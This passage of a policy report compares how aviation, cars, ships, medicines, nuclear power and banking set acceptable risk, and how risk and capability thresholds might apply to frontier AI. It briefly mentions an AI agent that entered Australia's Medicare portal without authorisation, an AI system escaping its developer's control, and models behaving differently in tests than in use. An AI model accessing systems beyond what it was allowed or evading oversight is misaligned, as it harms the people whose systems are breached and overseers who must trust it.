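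A manufacturer could not confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour through test flights. Even with no failures, it would need about three billion flight hours to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the limit, which would take a hundred aircraft flying day and night more than 3,400 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and multiply the rates. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. This holds only if the failures are independent, so the guidance tells manufacturers to look for anything that could disable both computers at once, such as a fire, a maintenance error or a design mistake.

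The regulators took the existing accident rate, decided that new designs should do no worse, and kept the figures because the results in service were acceptable. They never had to agree on the value of a life or the benefits of flying. This approach was possible only because aviation had an accident record to start from, which frontier AI doesn't have for catastrophes.

### Why did governments agree?

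Shared airspace made some common rules almost unavoidable. Two pilots from different countries flying toward each other need the same rule about which way to turn, and neither country gains by having its own. The rules under the Chicago Convention apply directly over the high seas, where no state controls the airspace.

Manufacturers had a commercial reason to want common design rules. They sell one model to airlines in dozens of countries, and different requirements in each would mean expensive changes to it. Only a few countries build large airliners, so a few authorities could settle most of the detail. ICAO's airworthiness annex is fairly general and leaves detailed specifications to national and regional authorities.

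Accidents are also hard to hide, since a missing airliner is news within hours. The treaty requires the country where a foreign aircraft crashes to hold an inquiry, admit observers from the country where the aircraft is registered, and send that country the findings. Authorities elsewhere can then check the same model in their own fleets. By contrast, Australia didn't notice the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it.

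Passengers and insurers also put pressure on airlines to be safe. Travellers may avoid an airline with a poor safety record, and an insurer that pays for a lost aircraft has reason to care how its owner maintains it. It is hard to say how much each of these pressures contributed, but they all gave governments something to gain from strict rules.

The power to exclude aircraft probably matters most for a comparison with AI. An aircraft has to arrive physically, so a country can turn away one it doesn't trust. It couldn't do the same with an AI agent that attacks its hospitals over the internet. An unsafe airline also kills mostly its own passengers, many of them citizens of the country that regulates it badly. Less of the harm therefore falls on other countries than with a contagious biological weapon or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

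### The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of mutual recognition

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and European and other authorities largely relied on its work when they accepted the aircraft. Two of the planes later crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In both cases a faulty sensor made the aircraft appear to be climbing too steeply. In response, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, although the certification rules do not allow a design in which a single failure may cause a catastrophe.

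Boeing had wrongly classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The strictest requirements, including the limit of one in a billion, therefore didn't apply. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing hadn't properly considered how several alarms at once would affect the pilots' response.

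When other countries accepted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, they also accepted its judgement that the aircraft was safe enough. After the first crash, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

After the second crash, the authorities stopped acting together. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the crash. Britain and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 12 March, while the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after new evidence linked the two crashes.

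The other authorities had little technical evidence on 11 March, so their early groundings don't prove that they understood the aircraft better. Some may have been more cautious, and China was also in a trade dispute with the United States. But passengers in the countries that acted early were safer because their governments could decide without waiting for Washington.

The authorities also differed on when and how to let the aircraft return. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. EASA did its own review, including test flights, and cleared it in January 2021. China approved the modified design in December 2021, but its airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. EASA and Canada also let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, a step the American instructions didn't include.

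Mutual recognition saved work in 2017, but it removed a second chance to find the mistake. A full review by every authority would be slow and wasteful, so a reasonable compromise is for the accepting authority to examine the new or unusual parts of a design and keep its power to ground the aircraft. EASA moved toward this after the crashes by reviewing more of the FAA's work. Congress changed American certification law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance carries out one of Congress's instructions, that manufacturers clearly document certain failures and how quickly pilots respond to them.

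### Why are learned components hard to certify?

Conventional software doesn't wear out, so it doesn't have a failure rate like a pump's. A mistake in the code is there from the first day and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise. Authorities therefore ask the manufacturer to follow a set development process instead of estimating the probability of a mistake. How rigorous the process must be depends on the consequences, from level D for minor effects to level A for catastrophic ones.

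That process depends on traceability. Engineers write down what the software has to do, connect each part of the code to one of those requirements, and test that the code meets it. With machine learning, engineers instead train a model on examples, and the training sets millions of numbers that no person chose. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, notes that people can't directly understand such a design or trace its details back to what the system needs to do.

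Testing can't easily fill the gap. If a model that looks for other aircraft in camera images is right 99.99 per cent of the time and checks one image a second, it will be wrong about once every three hours. Most of those errors would be harmless, since the next image may correct them. But that error rate is still very far from one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and no realistic set of test images could show that the model met that standard.

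The test images may also differ from what the aircraft encounters in service. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* mentions rare weather, unusual equipment failures and incomplete sensor data. A model trained on few images of freezing fog could fail on every flight through it, so its average accuracy would be a poor measure of the risk on those flights.

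A manufacturer also cannot install two copies of a model and multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail, because both would make the same mistake on the same image. Two models with different designs may still fail together if their training data is similar.

A conventional backup is more promising. If a learned component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and a separate radar-based system misses one such failure in 100,000, together they would let through one dangerous failure in a billion hours (10^-4 × 10^-5). This holds only if bad conditions such as heavy rain don't defeat both systems, and only for tasks that a simpler system can check.

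### What are the aviation authorities doing about AI?

SAE International and EUROCAE, whose members include manufacturers and authorities, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its draft standard covers models that engineers train on labelled examples and that don't change once in service. Manufacturers can't use it for anything above level C, which rules out components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The two organizations describe this limit as a guard against uncertainty about a new technology.

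The restriction is sensible, but it depends on correctly judging what a failure could do. The 737 MAX shows how that judgement can go wrong, especially if it relies on a pilot noticing the problem in time.

Progress on the standard has been slow. The first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, but in October 2026 its EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the planned document the first international standard of its kind.

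EASA is writing regulation at the same time, and published its first proposal on AI in November 2025, AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, because the EU has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account in its aviation rules. It covers AI that assists people or works with them, and sets general standards on assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. The comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

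In June EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The Chicago Convention has covered part of this since 1944 by forbidding pilotless aircraft to fly over another country without that country's special authorisation.

Certification has started with narrower tools. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said the agency might in early 2026 certify an AI system for detecting other aircraft, with continued safety assessment once it was in service. Continued assessment makes particular sense for a learned component, because in service it will encounter conditions that its training data lacked.

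The FAA has concentrated on guidance and cooperation. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. An approval of learning AI could go out of date as soon as the system learns something new. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA pledged to harmonise how they approve advanced technologies and to speed up the safe introduction of automated equipment on the flight deck (FAA, 2026). Their leaders will meet regularly to check progress. The pledge doesn't cover what evidence either agency will accept for a learned component, which is harder to agree on.

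American manufacturers want aviation authorities to coordinate more closely on AI. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* asks regulators not to "move in isolation", because rules that one of them adopts too quickly may be impossible to harmonise later. The association wants regulators to recognise each other's safety findings and ICAO to align the rules worldwide. It also warns against a race to the bottom among countries seeking an advantage in AI.

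Aviation's record supports these requests fairly well, as long as each authority can still refuse or ground an aircraft. Two other requests are more likely to cause disagreement.

The association says that AI shouldn't face higher safety requirements than conventional equipment with the same risk. This is reasonable for the required level of safety, since a crash is just as bad for passengers whether a learned model or ordinary code caused it. But the authorities may need different evidence to be equally confident in a learned model, and until they have it, equal treatment would mean accepting more uncertainty. This is why the draft standard's limit at level C is stricter than the rule for conventional software.

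The association also says that bias and discrimination fall outside the job of aviation safety regulators. EASA's proposal covers ethics, partly because of the AI Act. The two sides could probably tolerate different rules on ethics, since an American passenger is no less safe if a European authority asks for an extra fairness assessment. They have much more reason to agree on what a manufacturer must prove before a learned component can control an aircraft that flies in both American and European airspace.

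## Which other sectors could agree on acceptable risk from AI?

Governments agreed on acceptable risk in aviation under conditions that other industries share to different degrees. Six of them would also help governments agree on AI:

- The same product crosses borders, so without an agreement many countries would have to examine it separately.
- Regulators can count accidents, and can therefore ask a new system to do no worse than the old one.
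- People in many countries face the same danger, so no government can treat it as someone else's problem.
- An international body already exists, with staff and procedures.
- Companies gain from a single approval and press governments to agree.
- The technology has little military value, so governments have less reason to hide it or deny it to rivals.

Accident counts probably matter most for agreeing on a level of risk, as they did in aviation, but the prospect of a single approval matters more for getting companies to support the talks.

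### Cars

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29, is a United Nations body where governments write common technical rules for vehicles. Countries in its 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a car approved in one can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which produces common rules without mutual recognition, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

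The two agreements suit different legal systems. In the EU, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects afterwards.

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, with the same text under both agreements. The vote under the 1958 agreement was unanimous, and 13 countries, including the United States and China, voted for the text under the 1998 agreement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the working party that drafted them expected them to take effect in January 2027.

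Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes what the draft asked of a manufacturer:

1. Define the conditions in which the system will drive, such as the types of road, speeds and weather.
2. Run a safety management system, with regular audits, from development until after the cars are on the road.
3. Test the system in simulations, on a track and in traffic, and show that the simulations are reliable.
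4. Write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
5. Monitor the cars in service, report safety problems to the authorities and store the data needed to investigate them.

A draft global regulation requires automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It doesn't put a number on that standard. A footnote in the EU's 2022 regulation, on EUR-Lex, suggests 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers set their own criteria. The European Transport Safety Council objected to that arrangement when the EU regulation was a draft, because it wanted authorities to decide what level of safety is sufficient.

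Regulators could check fairly quickly whether robotaxis meet the EU's limit. Companies ran about 8,000 robotaxis in the United States and China in 2025. If each drives ten hours a day, the fleet drives about 29 million hours a year, and at the EU's limit there would be about three deaths in that time. If there were none in 30 million hours, regulators could be 95 per cent confident that the fleet met the limit. But no single company runs the whole fleet, and a major software update makes earlier hours less informative.

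The figure is also stricter than the American road record. At about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour, American roads have about 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours of driving. But the limit may not stay acceptable as fleets grow. The International Energy Agency's highest forecast for 2035 is three million robotaxis. At the same limit, a fleet of that size would have about 1,100 deaths a year.

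Most of the industry supports common rules. MEMA (2026), which represents American vehicle suppliers, called the draft a meaningful step. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the cars sold in the United States, supported it but would oppose any American version that conflicts with self-certification. The Alliance also objected that nobody can yet measure the "competent and careful" standard and that a flat ban on causing collisions is unachievable.

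The complaint about measurement is reasonable because two authorities could read the phrase differently and approve different cars. The carmakers want objective tests, and ETSC wants authorities to set the level. Both demands support having a public number, though the two groups would probably disagree about how strict it should be.

Countries also have to put the global rule into their own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should start that process, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides it can't adopt the rule. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text. In October 2026 the country still had no uniform federal rules for automated vehicles, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026). Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out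 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that NHTSA is working on narrower rules, such as a standard for the cyan lamps that manufacturers may fit to show that a car is driving itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records a session in which China's representative said the country is writing more detailed national rules based on the global text.

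Even full agreement on safety wouldn't open every market. A US rule issued in January 2025 bars, on national security grounds, cars with Chinese automated driving software, starting with the 2027 model year.

### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will gather experience with the code, adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. The code also covers ships with crew on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

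An autonomous ship must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. IMO's older guidelines for assessing safety rules contain illustrative numbers, including a maximum tolerable annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a crew member. That figure is of little use for a ship with no crew, because an accident would mainly kill people on other vessels or ashore.

Shipping meets most of the conditions. A cargo ship may visit a dozen countries in a year, and a collision can kill sailors from several others. Owners can easily seek looser rules by registering a ship in a country with which they have few ties, but ports can inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main shipowners' association, generally prefers worldwide IMO rules to regional ones. Seafarers' unions have worried about jobs and about safety on ships without crews. Navies also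 want crewless vessels, but IMO's safety rules don't apply to warships.

The main obstacle is the lack of accident data on autonomous ships. Regulators can count the accidents of conventional ships, but too few ships sail without a crew to allow a comparison yet, so a voluntary phase makes sense.

### Medicines and medical devices

Drug regulators and companies write common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which began in 1990 with Europe, Japan and the United States. They have already agreed on an acceptable risk from drug impurities that may damage DNA. The default limit is a daily dose that would cause at most one extra cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime.

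That number is unrelated to AI, which companies mostly use before a drug reaches patients, for example to find promising molecules or analyse trial data. In January 2026 the American and European drug regulators published ten shared principles for such uses, none of which limits errors. Regulators have less need to agree on how often AI may be wrong when it proposes molecules, because clinical trials should reveal a bad one. They have more reason to agree when AI analyses trial data, because a mistake could hide a drug's dangers from every country that relies on the trial.

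Medical devices may themselves contain AI. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in January 2025. The main international standard on device risk leaves each manufacturer to define acceptable risk. Manufacturers generally welcome shared procedures. Five countries, including the United States and Japan, already use a single audit programme for device factories. The trade association MedTech Europe has complained that the EU's AI Act duplicates existing device law.

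Regulators can measure a diagnostic tool's errors before anyone buys it by running it on scans whose correct diagnosis is already known. But countries may have good reasons to accept different error rates. Suppose a tool misses 8 in 100 cancers. Patients in a country whose radiologists miss 5 would be worse off if it replaced them, while patients in a country with hardly any radiologists could benefit a lot. Both countries would gain from measuring misses the same way, but having to meet the same limit would hurt one of them. Each can set its own limit without endangering patients in the other.

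### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators use explicit risk numbers, but those numbers differ between countries. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the American limits as one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years and one large radioactive release per million. They report that France uses a stricter limit for reactor failure. Britain relies less on numbers and asks operators to reduce risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets worldwide safety standards, but many aren't binding, and national authorities decide the details.

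The American figures are goals more than strict licence conditions. They come from a 1986 policy under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident.

Such numbers are hard to check against experience. The world has about 440 power reactors, so if each were at the American limit for core damage, there would be one such accident about every 23 years. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than the limit, but five cores are a small sample, and three of them melted in the same disaster.

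In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles on AI in nuclear facilities, though the principles don't set a risk level for AI. Reactor vendors want countries to accept standard designs, and the World Nuclear Association has campaigned for this for years. But each government licenses the plants on its own territory, and the link to weapons makes governments reluctant to share some information. Regulators could agree more easily on an AI tool that detects worn pumps than on a system that controls the reactor, because the tool has little military value.

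### Banking

The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its standards aren't legally binding, but its members promise to put them into national law. One standard sets a numerical risk level, requiring banks that use their own models for credit risk to hold enough capital to absorb the losses of all but the worst year in a thousand.

The number can be no more accurate than the model that produces it. Lehman Brothers reported capital well above the international minimum days before it collapsed in 2008. AI could make this problem worse if many banks bought similar models and sold the same assets at the same time. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned about such correlation in 2024.

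The Basel Committee has studied AI, but supervisors mostly apply their general rules on banks' models to it. Large banks operate in many countries and like consistent rules, but they don't always want strict ones. American banks fought a 2023 proposal to implement the latest Basel standards, and a year later the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version that would raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about half as much. Banks would probably also resist an AI rule that raised their capital requirements.

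### Which sectors are the best candidates?

| Rank and sector | AI rules in late 2026 | Numerical risk level | Industry's position | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cars | Global rule adopted in June | None in the global rule; EU suggests 10^-7 deaths an hour | Broad support; US carmakers defend self-certification | The US may not adopt the rule |
| 2. Ships | Voluntary code; binding version planned for 2032 | None for AI; illustrative figures for shipping in general | Shipowners favour global rules; unions are wary | Few autonomous ships to learn from |
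| 3. Medical devices | Non-binding shared principles | None; manufacturers set their own | Support for single audits | The right limit depends on local health care |
| 4. Medicines | US and EU principles | One extra cancer in 100,000 people for some impurities, not for AI | Companies help write common guidelines | AI's errors are hard to separate from the drug's effects |
| 5. Banking | General rules on models | Capital for all but one year in 1,000, not specific to AI | Support for consistency, resistance to higher capital | Crises are rare and models can share errors |
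| 6. Nuclear power | Joint principles from three regulators | US goal of one core damage in 10,000 reactor-years, not specific to AI | Vendors want standard designs | National licensing and military links |

Cars are the strongest candidate because crashes are frequent enough to measure how often they happen, carmakers want to sell one system in many countries, and governments have already adopted a common text. Ships come second because the International Maritime Organization has a timetable for binding rules, which ports can enforce, but countries may need experience at sea before they can agree on a number for acceptable risk.

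Medical devices could rank above ships if the goal were a shared test instead of a shared limit. Although ICH has the best record of agreeing on detail, medicines rank lower because drug regulators can usually judge the finished product without settling how reliable the AI was. Banking ranks narrowly above nuclear power, mainly because banks already apply a common risk number across borders. Nuclear regulators, however, have more experience of requiring proof of safety before allowing operation.

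### A component and a general-purpose model

All six sectors can regulate AI as a component with a defined task. For example, a car's driving system has to keep the car in its lane and avoid pedestrians, on specified roads and in specified weather. Regulators can list the situations the system should handle, test a sample of them and watch for failures once it is in use.

A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, because users choose the task after release. The same model might summarise a ship's maintenance log, advise a doctor, write a bank's software and help someone attack a hospital. A car regulator could check that a voice assistant built on the model can't steer the car, but it has no authority to test whether the model can help make a biological weapon, and drug regulators don't test chatbots for that either.

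Some of the worst harms therefore fall outside every sector. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal wasn't part of a car, a medical device or any other product that a sector regulator had approved.

A fault can also appear in many sectors at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. A flaw in a widely used general-purpose AI model could spread in a similar way.

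Suppose regulators of hospitals, banks and shipping each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that the AI in their sector fails badly. The chance that all three sectors fail in the same year is one in a billion if they use separate models that fail independently, but it could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if they all use one model with a hidden flaw. Each regulator would still find that its own sector met the limit.

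A company can make a general-purpose model more like a component by restricting its inputs and what it may do. Regulators could then test the restricted product, or they could keep general-purpose models out of critical tasks, as a 2025 EU draft on drug manufacturing would do. Either approach protects the sector's customers but doesn't make the underlying model safer for people who use it elsewhere.

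### Could sector agreements prepare a wider one?

Some of the methods would also work for general-purpose models. A developer could write a safety case, let auditors examine how it manages risk, and keep monitoring the model after release. Governments could also use one text under two legal systems. The United States and the EU disagree about who should certify a car, but both voted for the same description of the evidence a manufacturer should have.

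Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which compared bodies for aviation, nuclear power and finance, recommends asking which of their functions AI needs instead of looking for the best one to copy. Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from consistent rules, but the advice fits the evidence from these sectors. WP.29 is useful for its methods of proof and ICH for its detailed guidelines, though neither has the authority to test a frontier model.

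Regular technical work can also build trust. According to Sidley, Chinese officials have played a large part in leading the working party on automated driving, and American officials helped write the same text while the two governments were competing over the technology. WP.29 also has a group on AI that is collecting definitions and examples for a reference document due in June 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. But this work mostly involves transport officials. Negotiators on dangerous models would come largely from security agencies, and they may trust their foreign counterparts no more than before.

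The sector agreements also don't set a limit on the risk of catastrophes that have no accident record, which would be the hardest part of a wider agreement. They have been slow to negotiate. The car rules took about ten years to write, and the shipping code won't be binding until 2032, while open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones. Governments shouldn't wait for the sectors to finish before starting on the common duties for frontier models.

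Regulators in other sectors could borrow the work on incident reports now. The global car rule counts a crash as serious partly by whether someone needed medical attention, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that this could include a person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. Regulators will have similar arguments over which AI failures are serious enough to report abroad, and they could start from the car rule's definition, which already has American, Chinese and European votes behind it.

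## Can an acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk be set?

Governments have no record of AI catastrophes to count, so they have to choose between two less familiar kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability or expected size of harm. A government might forbid the release of any model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack killing 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The legal cut-offs based on amount of computation are cruder, and regulators use them mainly to decide which models to examine.

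A risk threshold directly expresses what the public cares about and how much danger society has accepted, which a list of worrying capabilities doesn't show. But testers can measure a model's capabilities more reliably than its risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore proposed that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

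### From a limit on risk to a test

The proposal works in four steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Write risk models, which trace step by step how a model's abilities could lead to harm.
3. Estimate the ability at which the risk would pass the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Test new models for that ability, and require the safeguards if a model has it.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the safeguards need a measurable target too. Once a regulator has set the acceptable risk and testers have measured the AI's ability, the risk model gives the minimum strength the safeguards need.

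An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a government accepts at most a 1 per cent chance a year that a new model leads to a successful attack on its power grid. When the result is small, the added risk is roughly

R = n × p × (1 − s),

where n is the number of groups that try each year, p is the extra chance of success that the model gives each group, and s is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. If ten groups try and the model adds 2 percentage points to each group's chance, the safeguards must stop 95 per cent of attempts. If the model adds only 0.1 points, it needs no safeguards, so 0.1 points is the capability threshold. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer would have to keep the weights private above that level.

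It is hard to find n and p. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts about what a given test result would mean in practice. The survey might ask, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The experts' answers could still be badly wrong. If 100 groups tried to attack the grid instead of ten, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5 per cent of attempts.

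Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They still see two advantages in writing thresholds down. If a company measures every danger in the same unit, it can notice when it tolerates far more expected deaths from one than from another. Committing to a limit beforehand also prevents the company from deciding, after it sees a worrying estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

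It can, however, produce a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking a different assessor to judge each step of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final figure, and letting the regulator check the result.

### What did companies promise in Seoul?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, and the UK government's publication of the same title (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

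The best evidence on delivery comes from *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards.

| Promise | Record of the five companies by late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All five had done so |
| Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards | Done, mostly by describing abilities or scenarios, without probabilities |
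| Explain how they chose the thresholds | Rarely done |
| Not develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had written down commitments of this kind, which they could revise |

The most important gap is in companies' explanations of how they set their thresholds. Anthropic gave one of the clearest, saying it had loosely modelled its levels on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues couldn't tell whether one company's thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research represented the same level of risk, let alone whether they matched another company's.

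The companies technically kept their promise on thresholds, because the Seoul text lets them define thresholds by ability instead of risk. But none of the five frameworks disclosed what chance of a catastrophe the company would accept. Campos and colleagues argue that each developer implicitly sets that chance when it decides how strong its safeguards will be. California's law hasn't changed this, because developers still choose their own thresholds.

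In Seoul, the governments of 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than a year later, in August 2025, Schuett, Choi and colleagues still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them, in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

### One benchmark, two answers

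A government might try to borrow a risk limit from another industry. In 2001 Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published a benchmark for major industrial sites. Under this benchmark, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

To extend the benchmark to larger disasters, the government needs a rule for how quickly tolerance falls as the number of deaths rises. A general form is

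F = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^a,

where F is the highest tolerable chance a year of an accident killing N or more people. If a is 1, tolerance falls in simple proportion, so a disaster with twice as many deaths must be half as likely. If a is 2, it falls with the square, and the larger disaster must be a quarter as likely.

| Deaths | Limit in simple proportion | Limit falling with the square |
|---|---|---|
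| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 10 trillion |

The two limits for a disaster that kills a million people differ by a factor of 20,000, although both start from the same benchmark and neither uses any information about AI. Under the proportional rule, such a disaster is no worse than a million separate deaths, while under the squared rule it is much worse, perhaps because hospitals, governments and food supplies would fail too. People can reasonably hold either view, and better tests of AI models won't settle which is right.

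The regulator based the benchmark on the risk that society had tolerated from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary. It never meant the figure to be applied to a million deaths, which is far outside that experience. The calculation shows how much the result depends on the rule, but neither result is a credible limit for AI.

Existing limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues report that, for accidents killing 1,000 people, a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. The two limits cover different activities, which may explain part of this 100,000-fold gap.

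Governments would also have to decide whether an AI risk limit applies to one model, one company or the whole world. If ten developers each stayed just within a limit of 1 in 100 million, the combined risk could be 1 in 10 million. American regulators faced a similar choice with rocket launches. They once set three separate limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same overall.

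### Why is this harder than for an aircraft?

Aviation regulators could start from data on real accidents, but for frontier AI, even a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If ten developers each worked for ten years without one, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the average chance of a catastrophe was below about 3 per cent per developer per year. To confirm in the same way that the chance was below 1 in 100 million, they would need about 300 million developer-years without a catastrophe.

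Combining the failure rates of parts, as aircraft engineers do, wouldn't work well either, because a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Attackers also adapt, so a safeguard that stops 99 per cent of attempts in a test may stop far fewer once people share a way around it.

The model also changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that further training or new tools can alter its risks. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not control when the model changes. A risk estimate made in January could therefore no longer apply to the system in use in June. Yet some harms take longer to develop than a model stays on the market. A terrorist group, for example, might need several years to develop a weapon.

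No single organisation has all the information it would need to estimate catastrophic AI risk well. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about terrorists and weak points in power grids. Each would have to share secrets with the other.

It is also unclear what an estimate should measure. If attackers could already use a rival's model, a developer may argue that its own adds little risk. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a major attack. Each company could meet a 1-point limit by counting only the risk added since the previous release, but the total risk would rise by 5 points.

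Expert judgement doesn't reliably fill the gap. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting ordinary events, gave a median of 0.38 per cent. The two groups had months to exchange arguments and still differed about eightfold. A good record of predicting elections or wars may also not carry over to an event that has never happened.

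### What did the OECD's consultation find?

In 2024 the OECD worked with researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI to run an expert survey and a public consultation on thresholds. Schuett and colleagues report the results. Of 379 invited experts, 166 took part and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Another 45 people answered the public consultation.

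| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
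| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

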